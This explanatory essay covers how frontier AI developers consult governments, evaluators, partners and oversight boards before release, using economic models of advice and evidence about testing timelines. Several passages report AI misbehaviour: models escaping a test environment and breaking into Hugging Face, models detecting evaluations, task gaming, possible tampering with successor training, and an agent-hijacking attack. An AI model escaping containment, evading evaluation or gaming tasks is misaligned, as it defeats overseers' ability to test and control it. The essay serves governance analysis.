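# Consulting third parties before releasing a frontier AI model while keeping the final decision

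## What it means to consult and still decide

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A small number of companies build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The company that builds a model usually also makes the release decision, which is the choice of when other people may use it. Before deciding, a developer may ask outsiders, such as a government testing centre, a nonprofit research group, a company that will sell the model or a committee of the board, to examine the model or the launch plan. Consultation in this sense means that the developer asks early enough for the answer to change the release, but stays free to go ahead whatever the answer is.

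### The stages of release

A model rarely goes from the laboratory to the public in one step. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out three stages: research in sealed environments, internal deployment to the company's staff, and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. External deployment often has two steps. Trusted partner organisations get the model first, usually to strengthen their own defences, and general release follows.

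Internal use of a model can harm people outside the company. Once employees use a model for practical work, they can give it access to the wider internet and to the company's chat system, code and internal infrastructure, and the risk rises with that access, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the OpenAI post. Harm can come even earlier, during testing. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that models under test, one of them unreleased, had escaped an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared this kind of accident to a new aircraft that crashes on a test flight and hits people who were never passengers. An adviser who first hears of a model a week before its public launch is too late to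 advise on these earlier risks.

At the trusted-partner stage, the developer mainly has to decide who gets access. Gold (2026) reported in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* that Anthropic held its Mythos model at this stage in spring 2026 because it was not comfortable releasing a model so strong at cybersecurity to the public. Partners are few and known by name, so the developer can monitor what they do and end their access.

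General release removes that protection. Anyone can sign up, including people who will work hard to get round the model's safeguards (the refusal training, filters and monitoring that limit what users can get it to do). A developer can still switch off a model it hosts, although this disrupts every customer who has built on it, but it cannot recall a model once it has published the parameters for download. Approval at one stage is therefore weak grounds for approval at the next, and advice about giving access to a dozen vetted partners may be of little use in deciding whether to release the model to the public.

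### Evaluations, safety frameworks and system cards

Much of the argument between a developer and its advisers is about the results of evaluations, which test what a model can do or whether its safeguards hold. An evaluation may test, for instance, whether a model can find an unknown flaw in a piece of software and write working code to exploit it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats the result of a single round as a lower bound on capability, since better tools and prompting may later draw out more, so a poor score is less reassuring than it looks. The framework also describes deciding whether a model has reached a danger level as a holistic judgement on all the evidence. People have to make that judgement, with test scores as part of the evidence, so an outside opinion can matter.

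A safety framework is the developer's standing set of rules for such judgements, written before any particular model is ready. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, lists what these frameworks share, including conditions for halting deployment, a schedule for evaluations and some form of internal and external oversight. Under the capability thresholds in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capability in an area such as biology or cybersecurity must have sufficient safeguards before deployment, and a model at "Critical" needs them during development as well. In September 2026 OpenAI placed its Astra model at Critical for cybersecurity. *Path to Astra*, also by OpenAI, explains that, given suitable tools and access, the model can find previously unknown security holes and work out how to exploit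 them, even in well-defended systems, without a human directing each step.

A system card is a report on a model's test results and safeguards that the developer publishes at launch. Someone who learns about a model from its system card is reading the reasons for a decision the company has already made. To influence the decision, an adviser needs the evidence earlier, usually as drafts, raw results or access to the model itself.

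### From notification to veto

Developers, officials and journalists often use "consultation" for several degrees of outside influence over a release. The table orders the degrees of influence from weakest to strongest.

| Form | What the outside party gets | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | News that a release is coming | The developer |
| Consultation | A chance to give its view while the release can still change | The developer |
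| Consultation with a duty to reply | A chance to give its view, and a written answer | The developer |
| Publication right | Freedom to publish its findings without the developer's consent | The developer |
| Veto | The right to stop the release | The outside party, if it objects |

In spring 2026, Anthropic briefed senior US officials on what Mythos could do. Gold mentions no request for advice, so this is an example of notification. The same report also contains an example of consultation. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share unreleased models with CAISSI (called CAISI until later that year), the US Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models. The centre evaluates the models for risks to national security and public safety before launch, but the agreements as reported give it no power to hold a model back.

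Duties to reply in writing are common elsewhere in public life, but a true example is hard to find among frontier developers. The closest written provision is a clause in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, under which OpenAI documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable and when that reasoning might stop holding. Recommendations from external experts inform the document "as available and appropriate". The document records the company's own reasoning, and experts whose advice it rejects are not entitled to an answer. Anthropic went further in practice with one reviewer. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses part of an Anthropic risk report, draws on the company's responses to more than two dozen questions and on five passages missing from the public version. Those responses are useful, but answering a reviewer's questions is less demanding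 than having to answer its objections.

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access close to an employee's, an arrangement called embedded evaluation. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about its risks, incidents and practices. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* adds that Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public. METR could therefore write that a model should never have been released, but it could not block the release.

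*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that regulators could eventually have a veto over high-risk models, authorising or refusing their deployment based on independent tests. Regulators could also require more tests or safeguards first. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both for all users. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that Fable 5 had launched three days earlier, so this was strictly speaking a recall rather than a veto. The effect on Anthropic was much the same, because someone else had decided who could use the model.

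### Four kinds of adviser

Deployment partners are companies that sell or host the developer's model, or build products on it. A partner knows what its customers will connect the model to, which of them work in hospitals or banks, and what breaks when the model's behaviour changes. It wants a reliable product on a date it can plan around, so its advice will probably be better on reliability than on rare catastrophes. If the developer ignores that advice, the partner can delay its own launch, decline to offer the model or turn to a competitor. The harm to the developer depends on how much of its revenue comes through the partner. There is little public evidence of partners acting as advisers. The vetted organisations that received OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in June 2026 were early users, and OpenAI did not disclose their names, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*.

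Governments have secrets that bear on the decision. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* concedes that the US government has classified intelligence and expertise that no private company can replicate. A developer may know that its model can attack a certain kind of industrial controller, but not that a hostile state has already infiltrated the power stations that use it. Officials want to find threats, from cyberattacks to military misuse, before a model spreads. They may also want to use the model before anyone else does. But they lack capacity. Jessica Ji of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Gold that CAISI has far less staff and computing power than the large companies.

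A government's options when a developer ignores it depend on whether the developer is based in its country. The home state, where the developer is based, can issue orders, as Anthropic found in June. A host state, where the model is only offered, may have less leverage before launch. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that neither company would give its new models to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

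Independent evaluators that have examined several developers' models can recognise a weak test, or a model that behaves well because it has noticed the test, sooner than a team that has only seen its own models. Evaluators want deeper access and the freedom to publish. Most also want to be invited back to evaluate the next model, and Reuters reports that experts worry about this because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. An evaluator that the developer ignores can publish its findings, if its contract allows that, or stop working with the developer.

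Unlike the other parties a developer might consult, an oversight body usually belongs to the developer. The best-known case is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Its members are likely to know less about a given model than the staff who built it, but they are further removed from the launch schedule and have a duty to an institution that will outlast the product. They can also do more than advise: The Decoder reported when the committee was created that it could delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns. KION's *OpenAI says board has final say on safety of new AI models* described an arrangement in 2023 under which management decides on release and the board may reverse the decision. For the chief executive this amounts to a veto, but the decision is still made within the developer, so a body of this kind cannot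 replace an outsider's view.

### Why ask at all

One reason to consult outsiders is that the developer does not know everything it needs to know. In 2025 a CAISI team probed ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and found two new security flaws. The testers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but they then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents and got an attack that succeeded about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). An attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on other websites. The team had early access, which helped it learn how the system was built, but it attacked the released version, so the case shows what outsiders can find but is not an example of catching a flaw before launch. Some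 knowledge is also spread across too many people for one company to employ them all. Before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside testers who spoke 45 languages between them and came from 29 countries, according to OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

The other reason is public accountability. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) gave both reasons early on, arguing that outside scrutiny before deployment makes risk assessment more thorough and objective and gives the public a way to hold developers to account. Anthropic makes a version of this argument in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). It says it cannot publish everything because some safety information would help attackers and some would help competitors, so it lets outsiders see the material and report their conclusions, much as bank supervisors place resident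 examiners inside the largest banks. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, divides the work in a similar way. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, says the law trusts companies, which have much of the expertise, to manage the risks and disclose their evidence, while public bodies check the claims.

A consultation can serve one of these reasons without serving another. A confidential conversation with an expert may greatly improve the decision but do nothing for accountability, because nobody else outside the developer learns what the expert advised.

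### Decoration, or a veto by another name

Critics object to consultation without a veto for opposite reasons. Some think the developer simply hears the advice, launches as planned and gets credit for asking. A good deal supports this view, starting with how weakly developers word their commitments. OpenAI says it "may" seek input from external experts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives another developer's framework 10% for having third parties vet its testing methods, and quotes that framework's commitment to involve outside actors "where appropriate".

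The developer also controls access to the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that early access has rarely begun more than a few weeks before launch. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators often get limited access, information and time. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers and evaluators also do not agree on what should happen to the results.

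Outside assessors can end up with less access than a developer promised. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. When the company announced its programme in November 2026, Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors' access includes source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. That is far more than they would need if the consultation were only for show, but it doesn't establish whether anything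 they find will change a launch.

Other critics fear that the adviser ends up deciding. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, set up a voluntary scheme under which developers give the US government access to certain models for up to 30 days before release. That same month, OpenAI held GPT-5.6 back from the public at the government's request. Altman told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a report in The Information cited by McNeal (2026) in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. *OpenAI acquiesces to White House AI worries about GPT 5.6* (The National, 2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step.

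The policy analyst Dean Ball, in *What Should Be Done* from his newsletter Hyperdimensional, calls the result a licensing regime whose requirements nobody knows, including the administration. Ball has since joined OpenAI, which has a stake in the question. But Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, which argues for mandatory vetting, also describes a standing government veto over releases as "already the status quo".

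Both complaints can be right because they are mostly about different advisers. A developer can ignore an evaluator on a short contract with few consequences. It cannot do the same with a home government that has just forced a competitor to withdraw two models, however polite the request. Anyone judging a consultation should first find out what would happen to the developer if it refused the advice, because that matters more than whether the agreement is called "voluntary". If refusing would have almost no consequences, the adviser can influence the decision only through the quality of its information and its reputation for honesty. Economists have built formal models of how much influence these can have.

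## What advice is worth when the adviser has no veto

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A person can have formal authority and very little real authority. Shareholders, for example, often have limited control over their board, and top executives may dominate it. A developer that consults without granting a veto keeps all the formal authority, but its adviser may still gain a good deal of real authority by knowing things the developer doesn't.

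### Who really decides

Aghion and Tirole imagine a boss and a subordinate who must choose among several projects. The projects look identical until someone investigates them, and at least one would be disastrous. Each person can put effort into investigating, and learns either everything about the projects or nothing. A boss who knows the facts picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate knows them, he recommends his own favourite and she approves it, because choosing blindly could be far worse.

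Suppose a developer preparing to release a model has a 30% chance of finding out for itself how to fix a weak safeguard, and an outside evaluator has an 80% chance. In 56% of cases (0.7 × 0.8), only the evaluator finds out, and the developer does best to follow its recommendation. The evaluator therefore settles the question more than half the time, even without a veto. If the developer tests more and raises its own chance to 90%, the evaluator's share drops to 8% (0.1 × 0.8).

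The evaluator will then probably also put in less effort. Its reward for effort is the value of getting its way multiplied by the chance that the developer stays ignorant, and that chance has fallen from 70% to 10%. An adviser whose interests differ enough from the developer's may even withhold a useful lead, since a better-informed developer is more likely to overrule it. An evaluator that can publish has other reasons to investigate, but a partner or an official who expects the developer to ignore the answer may not bother.

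On most questions about a new model, the staff who trained it know more than any outsider. An outside adviser therefore has real authority mainly over matters that it alone knows about, such as a government's intelligence on active attackers. By the same reasoning, the launch team has real authority inside the company. OpenAI's board committee can delay a release, but that power would be of little use if everything the committee knew came from people who wanted to launch. Aghion and Tirole observe that company directors who wait for the documents before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp the annual report. They also show that a boss is more likely to rubber-stamp a decision when it is urgent.

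An uninformed boss still has one useful power, which is to refuse to approve anything until her subordinate gives her evidence that rules out the disastrous project. A board committee could treat a launch team this way, but only if it could check the evidence. Much advice about a release is opinion that nobody can check, and in those cases the adviser's motives matter a great deal.

### Why advice comes out coarse

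Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) studies what economists call "cheap talk", in which an adviser knows something the decision-maker doesn't and can say anything without penalty. It shows that when the two want different things, the adviser in effect divides the possible facts into blocks and reveals only which block contains the truth. Kono and Kandori's *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (2021) identifies mistakes in the proof and gives a correct one, so the theorem still holds.

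The simplest version, with the payoffs set out in *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007), fits a release decision fairly well. In it, the danger of an AI model lies on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely as far as the developer knows. The developer chooses how much to restrict the release, also from 0 to 1, and wants the restriction to match the danger. A cautious evaluator knows the true danger and wants 0.05 more restriction than the developer does. This gap is the evaluator's bias, b. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual restriction and the one it wants. The 0.05 is only an illustration, and a real evaluator's bias would be hard to measure.

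The evaluator can't simply report the danger level. If the level were 0.40 and the developer believed whatever it heard, the evaluator would say 0.45 and get the release it wanted. The developer, expecting this, would subtract 0.05. The evaluator would then say 0.50, and so on until the developer could learn nothing from the reports.

Broad categories survive because exaggerating means jumping a whole category, which usually overshoots what the evaluator wants. Their boundaries follow in three steps:

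1. On hearing a category, the developer chooses the middle of it, which is its best guess.
2. At the boundary between two categories, the evaluator must be equally happy with either response. The boundary plus 0.05 therefore has to lie halfway between the two middles.
3. This makes each category 4b, or 0.2, wider than the one below it. Three categories with widths x, x + 0.2 and x + 0.4 must add up to 1, so x is 0.133. With four categories, 4x + 1.2 would have to equal 1, which would make x negative, so three is the maximum.

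| Evaluator's message | True danger | Developer's response |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.133 | 0.067 |
| Medium | 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.300 |
| High | 0.467 to 1 | 0.733 |

At a danger of 0.467, for instance, the evaluator would like a restriction of 0.517, which is halfway between 0.300 and 0.733.

Within a category of width w, the developer's average squared error is w²/12. The danger falls in that category with probability w, so the expected loss across the three categories is (0.133³ + 0.333³ + 0.533³)/12, or about 0.0159. With no advice it would be 1/12, or about 0.0833. An adviser with a known bias, no proof and no veto can therefore cut the developer's expected loss by about four-fifths.

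That is the best case. The same game has another stable outcome, in which the developer ignores the evaluator's advice and the evaluator, expecting this, has no reason to choose its words carefully. Neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone. This is close to what critics mean when they call consultation decoration. A developer could get stuck in this outcome even if the evaluator's bias is fairly small, and it is the only outcome once the bias reaches 0.25.

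The categories are also uneven. A cautious evaluator's "low" covers 13% of the scale and its "high" covers more than half, so its "low" is much more precise. If a deployment partner wants 0.05 less restriction than the developer, its "safe to launch" covers more than half the scale and its most serious warning covers only the top 13%. A developer therefore learns most when an adviser's report goes against the adviser's own leaning. Blume and colleagues describe a related result by Morgan and Stocken (2003) for a decision-maker who is unsure of the adviser's bias. An adviser who in fact has no bias can convey the exact truth at one end of the scale, where a biased adviser would not want to push the decision.

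### What it costs to keep the decision

*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) asks whether the decision-maker would do better to let the adviser decide. In the example, an evaluator with the final say would always choose a release 0.05 more restricted than the developer wants. The developer's loss would be the square of that bias, b² = 0.0025, which is less than a sixth of its loss when it keeps the decision. By keeping control, the developer avoids a small, predictable bias but makes larger errors because the information it gets is vague.

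The same calculation for other values of b gives the following losses to the developer, assuming the most informative outcome each time.

| Adviser's bias | Categories | Loss if the developer decides | Loss if the adviser decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 |
| 0.25 | 1 (no information) | 0.0833 | 0.0625 |
| 0.30 | 1 (no information) | 0.0833 | 0.0900 |

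The developer does better by handing over the decision when the bias is below about 0.29. Dessein found that, in general, handing over is better as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty. He also found that a decision-maker who hands over the decision but keeps a veto usually does worse than one who keeps no veto, unless the conflict is extreme. Taken at face value, this is a case against consulting others while keeping the final decision.

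The case is weaker for real releases because a real developer has run its own tests, whereas the developer in the example knows nothing about the danger. Suppose these tests have narrowed the danger to a band 0.1 wide, and the evaluator knows which band. If the developer chooses the middle of the band, it loses about 0.0008, a third of what it would lose by letting the evaluator decide. The evaluator's unsupported opinion also becomes useless, because the evaluator's bias is now large compared with the remaining uncertainty.

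How much a decision-maker loses by keeping control also depends on the kind of decision. *Accept or Reject* analyses a yes-or-no choice and finds that an uninformed decision-maker who listens to advice gets the same outcome as one who delegates. Whether to launch at all is roughly such a choice. Dessein's argument applies better to questions with many possible answers, such as how many customers should get the model first or how strict the filters should be.

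Advisers also choose what to study. Deimen and Szalay (2017) examined an expert who can learn what would be best for himself and what would be best for the decision-maker. If he has the final say, he studies only his own interests. If he has to persuade the decision-maker, he knows she will discount advice based on what he learned about his own interests, which can give him a reason to study what matters to her. When it does, taking advice is better than handing over the decision. Aghion and Tirole found that an agent investigates harder when nobody can overrule him. Both effects may be real, so an evaluator with a veto might test more but aim more of its tests at its own concerns.

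A developer can recover some of the lost information without giving up the decision entirely. Blume and colleagues report two ways to do this. Krishna and Morgan (2004) showed that a two-way exchange before the final message can nearly always improve on a single message. Goltsman and others (2007) showed that the decision-maker does better still by committing to an arbitrator who acts on the adviser's reports. A developer could approximate this by writing down, before testing starts, what it will do for each possible result. The developer would lose some freedom, but the evaluator could report more precisely because it would know what would follow from each result.

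### Evidence that the developer can check

Cheap talk is the least favourable case, because the adviser can say anything. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts it with an approach that Grossman and Milgrom each began in 1981, in which advisers can withhold information but cannot lie. Under the right conditions, even a biased adviser then discloses everything. An adviser who shares test logs is in roughly this position if the developer can rerun the tests.

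Suppose a deployment partner wants to launch a model and has scored the model's reliability from 1 to 5, with each score equally likely. It can show the developer its test log or say nothing. If the developer treated silence as an average score of 3, a partner with a 4 or a 5 would show its log. Silence would then mean a score of 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so a partner with a 3 would show its log as well. That would leave only 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5, so a partner with a 2 would also show its log. Only a partner with a 1 gains nothing by showing its log, so the developer can infer a score of 1 from silence.

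A developer can learn from a partner's silence about a test only if it knows that the test took place and which outcome the partner favors. The developer must also be able to check the test log, and the partner must be able to share it with little effort or risk. Any of these conditions can fail before a release. An evaluator with too little access may have no result to show, so the developer can't infer anything from its silence. A government may have decisive evidence that it can't reveal without exposing a source, so it must rely on claims the developer can't check, even though it may know more than anyone else.

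An evaluator could apply the same reasoning to the developer and assume the worst about any test result missing from the evidence it receives. But the developer may have withheld the result only to protect commercial or security secrets. A list of tests agreed in advance makes missing results easier to spot.

An adviser's motives matter much less when the developer can easily reproduce the adviser's evidence. If testers report an attack like the one CAISI built against ChatGPT Agent, the developer's engineers can run it themselves. They don't have to judge whether officials were too cautious or wanted the capability for their own use.

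Reproducible findings can still give a slanted picture if the adviser ran only some of the relevant tests. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei, 2015) finds that an adviser who must spend resources to get information passes on everything she learns. But her bias may already have affected what she chose to learn. For example, an evaluator worried about biological weapons could report every result faithfully but never test whether the model helps with fraud.

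### Dealing with the same adviser again

Developers often consult the same advisers about one model after another, which gives both sides a reputation to protect. Aghion and Tirole sketch how a boss who deals with many subordinates can gain by overruling them only when their proposals would seriously harm her. Subordinates then keep investigating, because they expect to get their way on everything else. If she dealt with a subordinate only once, she would overrule him whenever she knew enough to prefer another option.

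A developer can build a reputation for taking advice by accepting recommendations that cost it little, such as a stricter filter or a clearer warning to users. That record shows only how the developer behaves when little is at stake, so it is weak evidence that the developer would agree to postpone a flagship launch, which could cost a great deal of revenue.

The adviser's reputation can also help. Olszewski (2004), as described by Blume and colleagues, found that an adviser reveals everything if he wants strongly enough to look honest to a decision-maker who has private information of her own. A developer can use its private knowledge similarly, by not mentioning a weakness it has already found and checking whether the evaluator reports it. One miss may only mean that the evaluator had too little time, but repeated misses would be a reason to trust its clean results less.

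But an evaluator that hopes for repeat work could soften its conclusions to keep the client, while still protecting its reputation by getting every fact right. This is another reason to read the findings separately from the recommendation.

### When other people bear the harm

The calculations so far count only the developer's losses, but people who took no part in the consultation may suffer most from a bad release. Suppose the public wants the same release as the cautious evaluator. The 0.05 gap, which looked like the evaluator's bias, is then the distance between what the developer wants and what the public wants. The public's expected loss under consultation is 0.0184, which is the developer's 0.0159 plus the square of that gap. It would be zero if the evaluator made the decision.

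The public may not side with the evaluator. A patient waiting for a medical product built on the model loses something from every extra restriction, and an evaluator that is blamed only for disasters may give that loss too little weight. Either way, a developer that values advice only by its effect on the company will ignore effects on everyone else, so it may spend too little on consultation even when it calculates its own interest correctly.

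Aghion and Tirole discuss a related argument from legal scholarship that a principal with the power to intervene should also be responsible for harm to third parties if the agent can't pay for the damage. A small nonprofit evaluator could not pay for the damage from a large cyberattack. By this argument, a developer that keeps the final decision remains responsible for the harm, even if every adviser told it to release the model.

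### What to ask an adviser for

An adviser's verdict of "safe to release" combines what it found with what it wants, and the developer can't easily separate the two afterwards. The developer should first ask for the findings, in a form its own staff can reproduce. For a broken safeguard, these should include the exact version of the model tested, the prompts and tools used, the number of attempts and successes, and a list of the tests that found nothing. Without this information, the developer can't tell whether 3 successful attacks came from 5 attempts or 5,000.

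Some evidence is too secret or too dangerous to share in full. An official who can't explain why a certain industrial controller worries the government may still be able to suggest that the developer test the model against it. The developer still has to trust the official that the test is worth running, but it can judge the result from its own evidence.

The developer should also describe several possible findings and ask what the adviser would recommend for each, before the adviser has any results to exaggerate. An evaluator that would delay the launch even after clean results reveals a strong leaning, as does a partner that would launch after a serious failure. Advisers may slant these answers too, but the developer will have them on record and, if the final recommendation differs, can ask which finding changed the adviser's mind.

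## Choosing whom to consult and setting the timetable

Choosing advisers starts with the developer's own questions, because only people with the right skill and enough time can produce findings that the developer can reproduce. The date by which the model must be ready for outsiders depends largely on who can answer those questions and how long they need.

### Matching the question to the adviser

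Developers can sign the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) to help show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. Signatories agree to always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people. OpenAI's governance framework covers the same four. Ordinary product failures, such as a billing assistant that starts making mistakes after an update, are mostly outside this list, but developers still have to consult someone about them.

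A developer assessing cyber capability needs to know what the model can do and what attackers would do with it. Testers can establish what the model can do. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws unaided, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal. Testers need realistic, well-defended targets to check either ability. What attackers would do with the model is mainly a question for a government, because the answer depends on who the attackers are and what they have already broken into. OpenAI credits the US government with intelligence, secure computing environments and the ability to coordinate with foreign partners. The companies that run the exposed systems know how quickly they could patch them.

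For biological misuse, a specialist such as SecureBio, a nonprofit, can test both a model's knowledge and whether its safeguards work. A question-and-answer test is quick to run. A human uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with the model's help and others without it, gives more direct evidence but takes much longer, so the developer has to ask for one early. Some of the relevant science is classified. The Code mentions proxy evaluations for such material, and government scientists could help design these without revealing classified information to a nonprofit.

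The risk of losing control of a model is harder for an outsider to assess, because it depends on the company as well as the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives two examples: whether the company's monitors cover every place where the model runs, and how the company responds to worrying behaviour. An adviser who can only send prompts to the model will not learn either of these things.

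Models also increasingly detect when someone is testing them. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam's warning that this is making it impossible to evaluate how models behave when they believe nobody is watching. Evaluators who study loss of control should therefore see records of the model's everyday work as well as test results. They can still reach useful conclusions. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies this risk, told NPR there is fairly strong evidence that current models that game their tasks are not doing so for a long-term goal beyond the task.

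Deployment partners are the best source on product risk, and their knowledge also improves other parties' tests. Under the Code, evaluations should match the tools and integrations the developer expects customers to use. A developer could first ask its partners which integrations they plan and pass the list to the evaluators, who could then test a model connected to a hospital's records as well as one in a chat window. Academics and members of the public may know more about manipulation than any company does, and the Code suggests surveys and community consultations that include vulnerable groups.

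Suitable evaluators are scarce. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Many have ties to the companies they assess. In September 2026, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture to provide embedded evaluators, although Accenture also helps another part of Anthropic promote its tools to businesses. A developer that insisted on advisers with no ties might find none with the right skills. It can at least ask each adviser to disclose its ties, which makes any bias easier to allow for.

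### When to ask again

Advice applies to one snapshot (a fixed version of a model) used under particular conditions. If the model or the conditions change enough, the developer needs new advice, though often from only one or two of the original advisers.

| Change | Example | Whom to ask |
|---|---|---|
| New model | A more powerful successor finishes training | Advisers on every serious risk |
| Large capability gain | An existing model gets new tools or more computing time per answer | Evaluators in the areas where it has improved |
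| Weaker safeguards | The developer relaxes a biology filter that blocks too many students | A biology evaluator |
| Wider access | A model moves from a dozen partners to the public | The government, partners and safeguard testers |
| Internal use | Staff connect the model to the company's code and the internet | An evaluator that studies loss of control |
| Incident | A similar model escapes a test environment | An adviser who can check for the same weakness |

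An existing model can become more capable without further training. A model that fails to break into a network in 10 minutes may succeed in 10 hours, or with better hacking tools. A developer that consults only when it launches a product with a new name will miss these gains.

Under the AI Office's Code, signatories run quick, often automated, tests at trigger points they choose, such as a certain amount of training compute or level of user access. They also carry out a full assessment, normally with outside evaluators, before the model goes on the EU market, and repeat it if something materially undermines their case that the risks are acceptable. A developer that deliberately makes such a change must finish the new assessment before offering the changed model on the market.

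Signatories can skip the outside evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. This applies only if they foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, its benchmark scores are no more than negligibly higher, and they know of no other change that would materially raise the risk. The test is sensible, but small gains can accumulate. Ten updates that each raise a score by 2% raise it by about 22% in total. A developer should therefore compare each update with the last version that outsiders tested, not with the update before it.

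Internal use may need its own consultation. Apollo Research argues that testing the final version could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could also run without authorisation inside the company, or tamper with the training of its successor. The Code partly covers this stage, because signatories agree to use a model, including internally, only if they judge the risks acceptable. But the clearest requirement for outside evaluators applies before the model goes on the market, so a signatory could start using it internally without them.

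According to its safety overview, OpenAI added a requirement that GPT-6 Astra pass an alignment evaluation, a test of whether the model behaves as its developers intend, before staff could use it. In September, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had named no outside partner and set no terms of access. OpenAI reached agreements with four outside assessors in November. It is most useful to bring in such assessors before a model first gets tools that could reach the outside world, even in a test.

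### How long testers have had

Testing periods shrank as competition grew. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, citing a Financial Times report, gives the testing time for GPT-4 as six months.

In 2024, OpenAI's staff squeezed the company's tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a May launch date, according to a Washington Post article that the Sun Journal reprinted. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. A member of the testing team said that a week was enough to complete the tests but was "not the best way to do it". A spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners. The week was for OpenAI's own tests, so it doesn't show how long independent evaluators had.

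By April 2025, OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, according to the same Financial Times report, as summarised in Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). OpenAI replied that it still put safety first, through automated tools and tests of nearly final models. Charnock and colleagues found that Anthropic's outside testers had only about a week each with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025.

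Practice in 2026 has been similar. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and ended up with four days, according to its disclosure, quoted by NPR. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. He expects the time shortage to get worse.

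SecureBio had a fifth of the time that evaluators recommend. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several of them have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. The EU Code requires enough time for the particular risk and method, and gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of what is appropriate for most evaluations. It is often read too strictly. Charnock and colleagues, for example, write at one point that it requires 20 business days for most evaluations. A signatory that gives testers less time isn't automatically in breach, but it should be able to explain why less was enough.

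Testers given one to three weeks can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they have to rely on existing tests and simple prompting. Charnock and colleagues explain that testers generally lack time to design new tests, build the software that lets a model work on long tasks, or repeat a test that went wrong. An evaluator without time to recheck a surprising result may also report a danger that doesn't exist, which may lead the developer to delay a launch unnecessarily.

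### Working back from launch

Suppose a developer wants to release a model to the public on 1 June 2027. Trusted partners will get access 14 days before launch, and the home government will get access 30 days before the partners, the longest period under the voluntary US scheme. The snapshot must therefore be ready by 18 April, 44 days before launch.

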